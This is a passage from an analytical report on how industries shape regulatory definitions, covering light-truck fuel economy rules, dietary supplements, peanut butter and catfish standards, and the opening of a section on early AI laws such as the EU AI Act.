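All-wheel drive would still count as four-wheel drive. S&P Global, which analyzes the car market, expected that the work factor might keep some versions of the largest SUVs, such as the Chevrolet Tahoe and Ford Expedition, in the truck category.

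The work factor is a better proxy than folding seats because it measures something trucks are meant to do, but manufacturers can still design vehicles to meet a work-factor threshold. NHTSA assumed that they would make towing equipment standard on vehicles that need it to qualify, so buyers who never tow could end up paying for the equipment.

NHTSA's administrator signed the final rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (NHTSA, 2026), on September 25, 2026. It amends vehicle classification and sets new fuel economy standards for model years 2022 to 2031. *Your Truck Could Be Considered A 'Car' Thanks To This Federal Rule* (Cuccio, 2026) reports that the rule changes the criteria for a light truck and will reclassify at least some trucks as cars. The three changes listed above come from the proposal, and NHTSA could have revised them before signing. They show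 the direction of the reform but may differ from the exact tests a 2028 model has to pass.

The same rule greatly weakened the standards. According to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026), NHTSA expects the new standards to produce a fleet average of about 34.9 mpg by model year 2031, up from about 30.1 in 2024. The previous rules aimed for 50.4. Part of the difference arises because NHTSA counted electric vehicles when it set the earlier standards and has since decided it may not consider them. NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026) reports that the required yearly improvement fell from 2 percent to at most 1 percent. The government estimates that the change will lower the average price of a new vehicle by $1,300. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, points to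 the $1,600 in extra gasoline spending in NHTSA's own analysis.

The same rule tightens a definition and loosens the standards, and the arithmetic of averages connects the two changes. Moving the invented wagons back to the car fleet lowers the truck average from 20.3 to 20.0 mpg and the car average from 27.5 to 27.1, although no vehicle has changed. NHTSA expected the same effect on a large scale from moving crossovers out of the truck fleet, so it proposed new targets for both fleets. A narrower truck category doesn't necessarily make the rules tougher, because how tough they are depends on the target set for each fleet.

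The line also matters less for now because Congress set the fines to zero in July 2025, so the company in the example owes nothing whichever category its wagons fall in. Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* reports that environmental groups are preparing to challenge the new standards in court even though they carry no penalties. A later Congress could restore the fines, and the definition would again affect what companies owe.

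### Lobbying, redesign and taste

Three explanations for the growth of light trucks compete, and they leave different kinds of evidence.

The evidence for redesign is strongest for particular vehicles. It is hard to explain the PT Cruiser's classification as a truck any other way, and the approach angles are at least suggestive. Besides the fuel economy rules, manufacturers had another reason to want the truck label, since light trucks were exempt from the gas-guzzler tax that Congress imposed in 1978 on cars with poor fuel economy. All of this was legal because the manufacturers met the tests as written. An AI developer might similarly build a model that stays just under a compute threshold.

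Buyers' tastes probably account for a large share of the growth in light-truck sales, since classifying a vehicle as a truck doesn't make people want it. People liked the space and the high driving position, and gasoline was cheap for much of the 1990s and again after 2014. SUVs also took about half of the European new-car market by the early 2020s, even though European rules don't divide family vehicles into cars and light trucks. The comparison is imperfect because European rules long gave heavier cars looser emission limits, but it is a reason to doubt that the American definition created the demand.

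NHTSA accepts that several factors contributed and that consumers came to prefer taller vehicles. It has some interest in blaming the definition, because it presents the new rule as a cure for distortions that earlier rules caused. Consumer taste and vehicle design also influenced each other. Once the rules made an SUV cheaper to sell than a comparable wagon, companies had reason to design more SUVs and advertise them harder, and buyers had fewer wagons to choose from. We can't tell from sales figures alone how much of the shift to SUVs came from preference.

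Lobbying explains the frozen standards much better than it explains the definition. The industry wanted the freeze, and Congress voted for it six years in a row. In the 1977 record on the definition, two manufacturers agreed with the agency's measurements.

### Did the industry capture the definition?

The light-truck category clearly meets the first part of the three-part test. Congress wanted to save petroleum, and it set work and off-road vehicles apart because they had different jobs. The category has also clearly shifted away from that purpose, growing from a fifth of the market to two thirds and taking in millions of vehicles that are used as cars.

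The case for capture is weaker on the third part. Carmakers caused much of the shift by redesigning their vehicles, but that points to capture only if they also helped set the line where crossing it cost little. The rule that let a vehicle miss one of five clearance measures later proved very useful to them, but nobody in 1977 was planning a low-nosed family crossover, so they probably did not foresee this use. Parts of the loophole, including the exemption for off-road vehicles, were also in the statute. NHTSA tightened the definition for model year 2011 and moved to do so again in 2025, which a captured agency would not be expected to do. The long delay after 2012 is more suspicious, and letters showing that manufacturers talked the agency out of acting would strengthen the case considerably.

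The riders come closer to capture. Carmakers sought them, Congress renewed them repeatedly, and they stopped a regulator from even preparing a stricter standard. But the lobbying may not have been decisive, because many voters liked their SUVs and many legislators had car factories in their districts. If it was, this was probably weak capture, since the standards kept some of their value and a later Congress dropped the riders.

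The administration had its own reasons for the 2026 rule, including its opposition to electric-vehicle mandates and its reading of what the 1975 law allows. Carmakers benefit from the lower standards, and their main trade group said that NHTSA "made the right call", so the rule is easier to misread as industry capture. But its change to the truck definition takes away a category that manufacturers had spent forty years learning to use.

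## Dietary supplements, 1948 to 1994 and after

American law lets companies sell vitamin pills, herbal extracts and protein powders as dietary supplements without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency once treated many of these products as drugs, which manufacturers must prove are safe and effective. The Proxmire Amendment of 1976 took away much of the FDA's power to do this, and the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 gave supplements their own category. While carmakers mostly redesigned their vehicles to fit a definition, supplement makers got Congress to change the definition, with the help of millions of letters from their customers.

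### What each side had to prove

A pill's category depended largely on what its seller claimed for it. When vitamin supplements appeared in the early 1940s, the FDA classed them as foods or drugs case by case. As Ozcan and Gurses recount in *Playing Cat and Mouse* (2018), the FDA sued a company called Kordel over medicinal claims in material it had sent to health stores. In 1948 the Supreme Court agreed that such material could help decide a product's category. After that, the FDA could treat a supplement as a drug because of claims in a leaflet, even if the label made no medical claim.

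*Deregulation and the Administrative Role* (Gilhooley, 2001) traces another part of the drug definition to 1938. That year, Congress extended the definition beyond products that treat disease to include products that claim to affect the structure or function of the body, so that the FDA could act against slimming remedies. Foods were exempt, but only for effects that came from taste, aroma or nutrition. A calcium pill could claim to build strong bones and remain a food, while a pill that claimed to block starch absorption was a drug.

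Substances added to food form a separate category, food additives. They need approval unless experts generally recognize them as safe, as they do most vitamins and minerals.

| | Drug | Food | Food additive | Supplement since 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval before sale | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Burden of proof on safety | Maker | FDA | Maker | FDA |
| Claims to treat disease | Yes | No | No | No |
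| Claims about the body's structure or function | Yes | Only for nutritional effects | No | Yes |

If a herbal capsule labeled "supports mood" were sold as a drug, it would need controlled studies showing that it is safe and effective before anyone could buy it. As a food, it could not carry that claim, because the effect is not nutritional. As a supplement under the 1994 Act, it can carry the claim if the maker has evidence that the claim is truthful and prints a disclaimer that the FDA has not evaluated it. The maker doesn't have to show the FDA that evidence first. If the capsule turns out to be dangerous, the FDA has to prove that it poses a significant risk.

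Before selling an ingredient that was not on the market before October 15, 1994, the maker must also notify the FDA 75 days in advance and explain why it expects the ingredient to be safe. But Noah and Noah (2006), in *A Drug by Any Other Name ... ?*, point out that if the FDA finds the explanation inadequate, it can stop the sale only by starting formal enforcement proceedings.

### From drug to food

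Ozcan and Gurses, two management scholars, reconstructed the campaigns from 375 trade-journal articles, 138 newspaper articles, 80 law-journal articles, 11 books, transcripts of six congressional hearings and 47 interviews. Thirty-five of the interviews came from the FDA's oral history collection, so the agency's side is well represented. Ten were trade-press interviews with people involved in passing the 1994 Act, and Ozcan and Gurses conducted the other two. They sorted what the firms said and did into category work, which concerns what a product is, and advocacy work, which gets people to press the officials who can change the product's legal status.

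Vitamins became popular in the 1960s and early 1970s, when the nutrition writer Adelle Davis and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Linus Pauling promoted them. In 1968 the FDA proposed a label stating that ordinary food supplied plenty of vitamins and that most people had no scientific reason to take supplements routinely. The National Health Federation, a group that campaigned for supplements, warned health stores that the agency threatened their business and sent them pamphlets, letters and pens for their customers. The FDA and Congress received more than 50,000 letters, and the agency withdrew the proposal in 1970.

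In 1972 the FDA proposed to require prescriptions for high doses of vitamins A and D. The Federation campaigned through the stores again, and this time customers sent Congress over a million letters. Three supplement groups also sued, and in 1974 an appeals court blocked the new rules for six months. Supplement makers used the time to lobby. They already had an ally in Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, who had heard from worried customers and store owners there. They persuaded 44 other senators to support them.

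In these years, supplement makers defined their products by their ingredients. They argued that nutrients are normal in the body and drugs are not, and they began calling their products "food". The FDA defined the products by their use, since people took the pills to prevent or treat illness. The Proxmire Amendment settled the dispute in the makers' favor. It barred the FDA from classifying a supplement as a drug because of its dose or combination of ingredients, though a claim to treat disease could still make a supplement a drug. In 1979 the FDA tried again, proposing to regulate vitamins and minerals as over-the-counter drugs, but it dropped the proposal after another wave of protest.

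### Two disasters and a capsule

After that, the agency mostly waited for safety problems or open drug claims before acting, and both arose in the 1980s. E-Ferol, a vitamin E solution for infants, caused 38 deaths in a crisis that began in late 1983. At the end of the decade, investigators attributed 37 or 38 deaths and about 1,500 other harmful reactions to L-tryptophan, an amino acid that people took for depression or bodybuilding. Newspapers blamed the FDA for failing to protect the public. The agency formed a health fraud unit, and product seizures rose sharply.

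Because the Proxmire Amendment had made it harder to regulate supplements as drugs, the FDA tried food law. It argued that the gelatin in a capsule is a food, so whatever the maker puts inside is a food additive. In 1988 it used this argument to seize two drums of black currant oil from Traco Labs. The argument would have shifted the burden of proof from the FDA, which had to show that the oil on its own was harmful, to the maker, which would have had to show that the same oil in a capsule was safe.

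In 1993, two federal appeals courts rejected the FDA's theory that a substance sold in a capsule was a food additive. One called the reasoning "Alice-in-Wonderland", and the other said a substance can't be an additive when there is no other food to add it to. Gilhooley, a former FDA lawyer, thinks the theory may have had some merit, because a capsule changes how palatable its contents are. Even so, the agency chose the category for the duties that came with it, much as the firms did.

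The FDA also used the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, which regulated health claims on foods. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah told a hearing that the agency rejected three quarters of the claims supplement makers submitted. The agency's raids damaged its reputation more. In 1992, pictures of armed officers entering a clinic in Washington State where a doctor gave vitamin B12 injections made national news. Ozcan and Gurses take their list of raids from *Life Extension* magazine, whose publisher the FDA had raided in 1987, so readers should treat the magazine's accounts of terrorized employees with some caution.

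### Winning over customers, then Congress

Supplement makers concluded that they would never be safe in a category that the FDA alone interpreted, and in 1992 they formed the Nutritional Health Alliance to campaign for a new one. They reversed their earlier argument and said supplements differed from food because people took them for particular benefits, at doses that ordinary meals don't provide. The FDA had also changed its argument, from one based on use in the 1970s to one based on ingredients in its gelatin theory. Neither side seems to have had a settled view of what makes something a food.

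Makers also attacked the agency's fitness to judge supplements, calling it ignorant of natural products and beholden to drug companies. Their advertisements used vitamins, the least controversial product, to represent the whole industry, even though amino acids and protein powders were selling well and L-tryptophan had recently killed people. In a 1993 commercial, officers burst in to arrest the actor Mel Gibson, who protested that he only had vitamin C.

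Ozcan and Gurses describe the advocacy work as a sequence in which each step prepared the next.

1. Makers first gained consumers' attention by linking supplements to a value that many Americans already held, the freedom to make their own decisions about health.
2. They then gave people a reason to act at once. They portrayed the FDA as a dictator and warned that access to supplements would soon end.
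3. Health stores turned the alarm into letters and calls. About 4,000 stands in shops invited customers to write to Congress, and on a "blackout" day in 1993 some 6,000 stores draped their supplements in black cloth and refused to sell them.
4. Congress, under pressure from voters, overruled the agency.

The campaign produced 2.5 million letters, which Ozcan and Gurses rank second in American history to the letter-writing over the Vietnam War. They call the makers' influence on consumers soft power and the resulting law hard power, and they argue that small firms can overcome a strong regulator by using soft power to obtain hard power. Uber similarly organized supporters and drivers to email California's regulator in 2013 and won a new category for itself, the "transportation network company". AI developers can already reach hundreds of millions of users through their apps, so they would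 not need shops to organize such a campaign.

The industry also spent more than $2 million on ordinary lobbying, and over 80 supplement makers gave money to Hatch's re-election campaign. His state was the center of the industry, and he had a significant investment in a Utah supplement distributor. In 1992 Hatch obtained a one-year moratorium from Congress on applying the labeling law to supplements, which gave the makers time to organize, as the 1974 court order had.

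Medical associations, consumer groups and large food companies supported the FDA, but it had no mass following. It tried to educate the public, often in a tone that letter writers found paternalistic. Drug companies might have been a powerful ally, but many sold supplements themselves.

This account of the sequence is convincing, but Ozcan and Gurses studied one industry that won twice. Without a similar campaign that failed to compare it with, it is hard to say how much the stores and advertisements added to what consumers would have demanded anyway. Ozcan and Gurses acknowledge that the growth of alternative medicine may have helped and that people react strongly to anything that affects their health.

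### What the 1994 Act changed

The Act exempted supplements from the rules on food additives and let manufacturers make claims about the body's structure or function without their products being classed as drugs. David Kessler, then head of the FDA, called the Act his greatest failure at the agency. Ozcan and Gurses describe supplements as a wholly new category, but Noah and Noah observe that Congress defined them as a subcategory of food. The difference matters little to manufacturers, because supplements no longer carry the same duties as other foods. Ozcan and Gurses also say that the Act ended the FDA's sole authority by creating a research office and a commission on labels. That seems overstated, since the commission, on which Gilhooley served, wrote a report and enforcement stayed with the FDA.

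Annual sales of dietary supplements rose from $4 billion in 1993 to $12.6 billion in 1997, after growing by only a quarter in the previous three years. Sales of over-the-counter drugs grew by 31 percent from 1993 to 1997, so a general increase in self-medication can't explain the jump. Some of it may be an artifact of the supplement figures, which come from various industry sources and show a rise of 64 percent in 1995 alone.

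The number of products has grown even faster. In *Dietary Suspects*, Traver counts more than 85,000, up from about 4,000 in 1994, and reports that many consumers wrongly assume the FDA approves them. The rules loosened in 1999, when a federal appeals court held on constitutional grounds that makers could use some health claims with disclaimers. They tightened in 2007, when the FDA issued detailed manufacturing rules covering testing, suppliers and production. Contamination still happens. NutraIngredients' *‘Two sides of the same coin’* describes outbreaks of drug-resistant *Salmonella* from moringa leaf powder that infected 97 people between November 2025 and February 2026 and hospitalized 26. Ordinary foods carry *Salmonella* too, so these outbreaks are poor evidence against the category itself.

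### The boundary in 2026

In July 2026 the American College of Physicians asked Congress to require supplements to be registered and approved before sale, according to Nutrition Insight's *NPA and CRN reject ACP call for US supplement regulatory overhaul*. The Natural Products Association (2026) replied that supplements are a distinct category of foods and that the physicians wanted to regulate them as pharmaceuticals. A spokesman for another trade group, the Council for Responsible Nutrition, also said that supplements "are not prescription drugs" (Stern, 2026, *‘Not prescription drugs’*). These arguments about categories are almost unchanged from the 1970s. The council does support a milder bill that would make companies send the FDA their product names, ingredient lists and labels.

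Trade groups disagree about the other boundary, which excludes some ingredients from the supplement category because companies investigated them as drugs first. A bill introduced in September 2026 would narrow the FDA's power to exclude ingredients on this ground. Daniells (2026) reports in *New bill seeks to fix drug preclusion provision* that trade associations welcomed it. But the president of the Natural Products Association objects in NutraIngredients' *Drug preclusion* (2026) that the bill would write the exclusion into the part of the law that lists prohibited acts.

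The FDA has started to move this boundary itself. In November 2026 the FDA (2026) proposed to admit N-acetyl-L-cysteine (NAC), which companies had sold for decades before the agency ruled it out in 2022. The agency had never before used its power to make such exceptions. It cited continuing consumer demand, but it also reviewed NAC's safety and found no concerns, so this looks more like a sensible correction than a favor.

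The split among the trade groups supports a criticism that Klopf, Fortwengel and Etter make in *Interdependent Formation of Symbolic and Regulatory Boundaries* (2024). They argue that earlier research, including that of Ozcan and Gurses, tends to treat an industry as a bloc with fixed interests. They studied home sharing, in which people rent out their homes to visitors, and followed the dispute over it from Vienna to the European Union.

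Participants first stressed the contrast between home sharing and commercial short-term rental, until the two were widely seen as different. A clear legal boundary came only later, after coalitions shifted and participants began to talk about compromise. Klopf and colleagues conclude that a shared sense of difference is necessary for a clear legal boundary but not sufficient. A study of one market can't show that it is always necessary. The claim that it is not sufficient fits supplements well, because many Americans surely thought of vitamins as something other than medicine long before Congress wrote that into law.

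### Capture or democracy?

On one view, the laws of 1976 and 1994 were democratic decisions that the losing side calls capture. Millions of people wanted them, and an elected Congress passed them. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA during the Proxmire fight, believed the agency could have beaten the health food industry but lost to "pressure from the American people." Before the 1994 vote, many members of Congress said they had heard more from constituents about supplements than about abortion, the deficit or health care reform. The FDA had also given people grounds for complaint with its raids and its gelatin theory. More than half of American adults now take supplements, and no later Congress has repealed the 1994 Act.

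This is a strong reply, but the letter writers were responding to the industry's framing of the issue. Schmidt also complained of industry flyers claiming that the FDA wanted to make vitamins and minerals prescription drugs, when its proposal covered only high doses of two vitamins. In the 1990s, advertisements warned people that they would lose their vitamins unless they wrote to Congress. Yet most vitamins and minerals already counted as generally safe, so they would have stayed on sale even under the food-additive theory. The exemption mattered most for herbs, amino acids and other substances without that status. Letters written to save vitamins are weak evidence of what the public thought about who should have to prove that those other substances were safe.

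For the three-part test, the stated public interest comes from the 1938 law, because the 1994 Act is itself the rule in dispute. In 1938, Congress wanted the FDA to have authority over products that claim to change how the body works, whether or not they claim to treat a disease. The 1994 Act clearly moved the rule away from that purpose, and the change has lasted 32 years. The evidence of industry action is better than in the cigarette or light-truck cases, because supplement makers organized their campaign in public and later described it in interviews.

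The Proxmire Amendment still looks more like democracy than capture, because people were objecting to a real FDA proposal to restrict some vitamins. The 1994 Act is better described as capture, at least for the ingredients that the campaign kept out of view. The most useful missing evidence would be a 1993 poll asking whether makers of herbs and amino acids should have to show that their products are safe before selling them. If most supplement users had said no, the charge of capture would be hard to defend.

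## Peanut butter, 1959 to 1971, and catfish, 2001 to 2016

Supplement makers beat the FDA with their customers' help. Peanut butter makers fought the same agency in the 1960s over how many peanuts a jar had to contain. They lost, and some of their customers had opposed them. Catfish farmers in the American South had more success in Congress. They wanted a narrow definition of catfish while the name helped their competitors sell fish, then a broad one once fish classed as catfish faced stricter inspection.

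### Three percentage points

The 1938 food law lets the FDA write standards of identity, legal recipes that makers must follow to sell a food under its usual name. Congress said the standards were meant to promote honesty and fair dealing in the interest of consumers.

In 1940 the FDA understood peanut butter to mean ground roasted peanuts, with or without a little salt. But some makers added sugar, and the big brands began using hydrogenated oil, which stops the peanut oil from separating. *When does it stop being peanut butter?* (Boyce, 2016) uses the agency's archives to trace the dispute to Jif, which Procter & Gamble launched in 1958 with only about 75 percent peanuts. The FDA responded in 1959 by proposing a minimum of 95 percent. In 1961 it lowered the proposed minimum to 90 percent and allowed more sweeteners because, according to the FDA's *Food Standard Innovations*, many people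 liked a sweeter product that spread easily.

The makers' trade association wanted a minimum of 87 percent peanuts. Its strongest supporters were the two market leaders, Corn Products, which made Skippy, and Derby Foods, which made Peter Pan. The Third Circuit's *Corn Products Company v. Department of Health, Education and Welfare* (1970) gives their recipes. Peter Pan was 9.6 percent dextrose (a sugar), 1.7 percent stabilizer and 1.7 percent seasoning, which left 87 percent for peanuts. Skippy was 8.5 percent hydrogenated peanut oil, plus seasonings. For Corn Products, the definition of a peanut ingredient mattered more than the percentage. It argued that the oil should count as peanut, which would have brought Skippy to about 95 percent without any change to the recipe.

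The FDA's hearing began in the fall of 1965, ran for twenty weeks and produced a transcript of nearly 8,000 pages. Ruth Desmond, co-founder of a consumer group called the Federation of Homemakers, questioned the industry's experts herself, without a lawyer. Procter & Gamble's lawyer tried to keep her out of the technical sessions, but the examiner let her stay. She demanded 95 percent peanuts and joked to reporters that this was how she expected to get 90. Not all consumer representatives agreed with her. The American Home Economics Association had backed 95 percent in 1959, but by 1965 it supported 87 and praised the smoother product.

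In 1968, the FDA issued its order requiring 90 percent peanuts. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it in May 1970, and the final standard appeared in the Federal Register in 1971. Products with fewer peanuts had to use another name, such as "peanut spread", according to the FDA (2006).

### Why 90 percent held

The court asked whether substantial evidence supported the FDA's choice of 90 percent, not whether 90 was the best number. It accepted that 87 percent might have been reasonable too. This standard gave the agency a large advantage.

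Most of that evidence came from the industry. FDA surveys in 1963 and 1965 found that a majority of makers already used 90 percent peanuts. Others had done so in the past, and those who fell short could comply by changing their recipe, without buying new equipment. Boyce found that FDA staff set out to exploit this split among makers. They decided to weigh each maker's letter separately and give little weight to the trade association's position, because it mainly reflected the views of its two biggest members. Desmond brought the case national attention, which made a quiet compromise harder. But the ruling does not mention her, and the surveys probably did more to win the case.

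The standard also had a loophole. Makers could add peanut oil to even out differences between crops, as long as fat made up no more than 55 percent of the product. A 100-pound batch could therefore contain 70 pounds of peanuts, 20 pounds of added peanut oil and 10 pounds of sugar and salt. Peanuts are about half oil, so the batch would contain about 55 pounds of fat, which is the limit. Corn Products showed the court that a maker could use the loophole to go as low as 68 percent peanuts. The judges replied that "language which circumscribes conduct is no match for human ingenuity" and that the FDA could amend the rule if anyone tried it. A government witness thought the danger was mostly hypothetical. Peanut oil was also expensive, so makers had much less reason to use this loophole than carmakers had to fit removable seats.

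### What the delay was worth

Peanuts were the most expensive ingredient, so makers who used fewer of them saved money every year there was no standard. The court record gives no prices, so this example is invented. A company sells 100 million pounds a year at 87 percent peanuts, using 3 million pounds fewer peanuts than it would at 90 percent. If peanuts cost 10 cents a pound more than the sugar and oil that replace them, the company saves $300,000 a year, or $2.55 million over the eight and a half years between the 1961 order and the ruling. A company at 75 percent, where Jif started, would save five times as much. One lawyer on the case remarked that it put many lawyers' children through college, and legal bills would reduce both companies' savings.

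The delay may also have changed what consumers expected. Desmond asked one producer whether it was accustoming them to fewer peanuts, and the examiner called this a significant question. If consumers get used to the cheaper recipe, a producer can later cite their taste as evidence for a lower standard.

The FDA was also responsible for some of the delay. Industry objections led it to suspend the 1961 order and later forced the hearing, but Nielson points out in *Rethinking Formal Rulemaking* (2014) that the FDA gave the matter low priority and waited more than six years to hold a hearing that needed only 30 days of evidence. Nielson is defending trial-style hearings, which this case helped to discredit, but the dates support him. ACUS, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, also blamed the FDA in *Rulemaking on a Record by the Food and Drug Administration* (1971) for not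 using methods that other agencies had adopted to shorten such hearings.

The same advice urged the FDA to steer people without lawyers toward written statements instead of full participation, which would have kept out people like Ruth Desmond. In the 1970s the FDA turned from recipes to ingredient and nutrition labels. The peanut butter standard survived, and when the big brands brought out reduced-fat versions in 1994, the FDA told them to call these "spreads" or ask for a new definition.

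### Not catfish, 2001 and 2002

Companies can also use a food standard against each other. A change in procedure in 1954 let any interested person propose a standard, and the FDA says the process then became a forum for trade wars. The catfish farmers took their trade war to Congress.

Catfish are an order of fish, Siluriformes, with more than 2,000 species in over 30 families. American farms raise channel catfish, from the family Ictaluridae, while Vietnam exports basa and tra, from the family Pangasiidae.

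Kobbeman (2004) writes in *Hook, Line, and Sinker* that the Vietnamese fish sold poorly in the United States as "basa" and no better as "white grouper". Importers then asked the FDA to allow the name "basa catfish", and the agency agreed because it already accepted "catfish" for fish from several families. Imports grew from 0.9 million pounds in 1997 to more than 18 million in 2002. The price American farmers received fell from 74.4 cents a pound in January 2000 to as little as 57.6 cents in 2003, while their production costs were 60 to 70 cents a pound.

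The farmers had a reasonable case on labeling. They had spent more than $50 million on advertising to persuade Americans to eat a fish with a poor reputation, and shoppers had come to expect a grain-fed fish from a clean pond. Senator Jeff Sessions of Alabama called the substitution of another species "economic adulteration". The jump in sales after the name change suggests that the word "catfish" was a large part of why people bought the fish. Still, "basa catfish" indicated a different kind of catfish, and Kobbeman argues that country-of-origin labels would have cleared up the remaining confusion.

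Congress chose a stricter remedy, and later returned to the definition for another purpose.

| Law or rule | Fish it covered | Effect on importers of basa and tra |
|---|---|---|
| Spending law, late 2001 | Only the family Ictaluridae could be "catfish" | The FDA could not spend money to admit their fish under that name |
| Farm bill, May 2002 | Only the family Ictaluridae could be "catfish" | A permanent ban on the name in labeling |
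| Farm bill, 2008 | "Catfish", as the Secretary of Agriculture would define it | None until the department issued a rule |
| Farm bill, 2014 | The whole order Siluriformes | Their fish would come under meat-style inspection |
| Inspection rule, effective March 2016 | The whole order Siluriformes | Exporting countries had to show that their safety systems matched the American one |

FDA's *Implementation of Section 403(t) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2002) told importers how to rename their fish. They could not use "Katfish" or "Cat Fish", but "Flat Whiskered Fish" would probably be acceptable. The guidance also warned that the name "peanut butter fish" would mislead people if the fish did not taste of peanut butter.

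The new names did not keep the fish out, and neither did the extra duties that the Commerce Department imposed in 2003 after finding that Vietnamese fillets were sold at unfairly low prices. The Congressional Research Service counts about 5.5 million pounds of catfish imports in 2003 and 238 million in 2012. American production fell by about half over the same period. Imported fillets cost much less than domestic ones, and American farmers were paying far more for feed. The name "catfish" probably helped basa enter the market, but basa seems to have stayed because of its price.

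### Catfish after all, 2008 to 2016

The 2008 farm bill moved catfish inspection from the FDA to the Department of Agriculture, changing the regulator in order to change how catfish was regulated. The FDA checks seafood plants periodically. The department keeps inspectors in meat plants while they operate, and it admits foreign meat only from countries whose systems it has found equivalent to its own. McCannon (2016) reports in *The USDA Catfish Inspection Program* that reaching that finding generally takes four to six years, and that the same group of senators was behind both the 2002 definition and the 2008 transfer.

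The 2002 definition that the farmers had won now worked against them. If the department had used it, American plants would have received daily inspectors and Vietnamese fish would have escaped inspection, because they were not legally catfish. The department asked for comments on both definitions in 2011. The next year, the president of Catfish Farmers of America said that imported species should face the same safety rules as domestic catfish. In 2013 Sessions, who had opposed calling basa catfish, signed a letter defending the inspection program because it would cover both domestic and foreign producers. Congress settled the matter in 2014 by applying the inspections to the whole order.

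The two positions are consistent, since a fish can be different enough to need its own name and still carry the same hazards. But the farmers favored whichever boundary put the burden on their competitors, and they probably wouldn't have asked for the broad one if it had let basa be labeled catfish again. Critics make a similar charge against large AI firms that support rules their smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

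The department let established exporters keep shipping during the equivalence reviews, and it accepted Vietnam's system in 2019. The reviews therefore did not cause the years-long shutout of foreign catfish that opponents had expected.

### What the auditors found

The farmers and some consumer groups argued that imported fish might have been raised in polluted rivers or carry residues of drugs that the FDA had not approved for fish farming. They also said the FDA inspected too few imports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had made a similar criticism in 2011, when the FDA examined only about 3.4 percent of seafood shipments.

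The GAO nevertheless urged Congress to repeal the program. GAO's *Seafood Safety* (2012) used the department's own estimate that the program would cost $14 million a year, with the government paying about 98 percent. The FDA was spending less than $700,000 a year on inspecting catfish plants. The department had also spent $15.4 million developing the program before it inspected any fish. The auditors noted that the $14 million estimate rested on incomplete data, but it would have to be 20 times too high for the two programs to cost the same.

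Much of the new inspection program would duplicate existing work. All three agencies required nearly the same plans for finding and controlling hazards. The FDA visited plants that processed only catfish every three to five years, and the National Marine Fisheries Service, which inspects for a fee, visited its customers at least quarterly, while the Department of Agriculture would visit daily. A plant that also handled other seafood could be inspected by all three and might have to enter the same information on two sets of forms. Fisheries officials added that continuous inspection suits meat and poultry because inspectors can see disease in a carcass, which they cannot do with catfish.

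There was little evidence that catfish was dangerous. The department named *Salmonella* as the main hazard, partly because the White House budget office considered it the most practical one to study. It could cite only one outbreak, from 1991, and the coleslaw served with the catfish might have caused it. One of the studies the department relied on had concluded that the bacterial risk from catfish was practically zero. Fisheries officials thought drug and chemical residues were the likelier problem, which was closer to what the farmers had been saying.

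The GAO answered the residue argument by pointing to a 2011 law that gave the FDA new powers over all imported food. Catfish made up only about 3 percent of seafood imports, so using those powers could protect people from far more than unsafe catfish. This is a good reason to prefer the FDA from 2011 on, but the FDA did not yet have those powers when Congress voted in 2008.

### Applying the three-part test

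The peanut butter standard had a clear public purpose, which was honest naming. The minimum fell from 95 to 90 percent after makers objected, but the FDA had concluded from public comments that consumers wanted 95 and would accept no less than 90. Desmond herself was bargaining for 90, so it is hard to call the change a shift away from the public interest. The industry then tried for years to lower the minimum another three points and failed, so this was not capture. Some makers profited from the delay, though the agency was responsible for much of it.

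The catfish name law comes closer to capture. Its stated purpose was also to protect shoppers from confusion, and it did that for anyone who wanted channel catfish. But it banned even accurate names such as "basa catfish", which that purpose didn't require, plausibly because of the farmers' lobbying. If this was capture, it was the weak kind, since sellers could no longer call these fish "catfish" but shoppers could still buy them.

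The inspection program meets the test more clearly. Its stated purpose was food safety, but Congress replaced a cheap system with a costly one without evidence that catfish was making people sick. The industry's campaign and the role of the same senators in both laws make it fairly plain that industry pressure was the cause. In Moss and Carpenter's terms this looks like strong capture, because the GAO expected no gain in safety to justify the cost and recommended repeal. The residue argument is the best reason for doubt, since the program could still be worth its cost, whatever the farmers' motives were, if daily inspection and the reviews of foreign systems keep enough contaminated fish off the market.

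## Which AI systems the first laws covered, 2021 to 2024

Congress could define catfish by naming a biological family, but the lawmakers who wrote the first broad AI laws had no settled classification to borrow. They had to decide what an AI system was, which uses made one dangerous, and how large a model had to be before its developer had extra duties. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the final text followed in June 2024. California's legislature passed a narrower bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. Companies lobbied over both and won exemptions in Europe and softer duties in California. But the compute threshold in the European law ended up at a tenth of the figure in a draft from the week before, which made it stricter.

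### What counts as AI, and as high-risk

The 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software built with any technique on a list that included machine learning, hand-written logic and ordinary statistics. Software companies and several governments objected that this definition would cover programs that nobody thinks of as AI. Negotiators dropped the list in December 2023. According to SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act*, the new definition follows the approach of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and separates AI from simpler software.

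A system now counts as AI mainly if it infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. A bank's program that learned from old loans which applicants to refuse is AI, but a program that applies the same rules generally isn't if employees entered them by hand. The change resembles what companies wanted, but this is weak evidence that they influenced it, because governments had their own reason to prefer a definition that other countries shared.

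Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety parts of regulated products and systems for listed uses such as hiring, education and policing. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Kutterer, in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, notes that the Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk. In the 2021 proposal, every system intended for a listed use was high-risk. Article 6(3) of the final law lets a provider out if the system poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

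- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It looks for patterns in past human decisions, without replacing them or influencing them unless a person properly reviews its output.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A tool that converts job applications to a common format could qualify, but not one that ranks the applicants, nor any system on the list that profiles people. The provider makes the first decision about whether its own system qualifies, even though it would bear the duties if the system did not. It writes down its reasons and registers the system in an EU database, and officials can disagree later.

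### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

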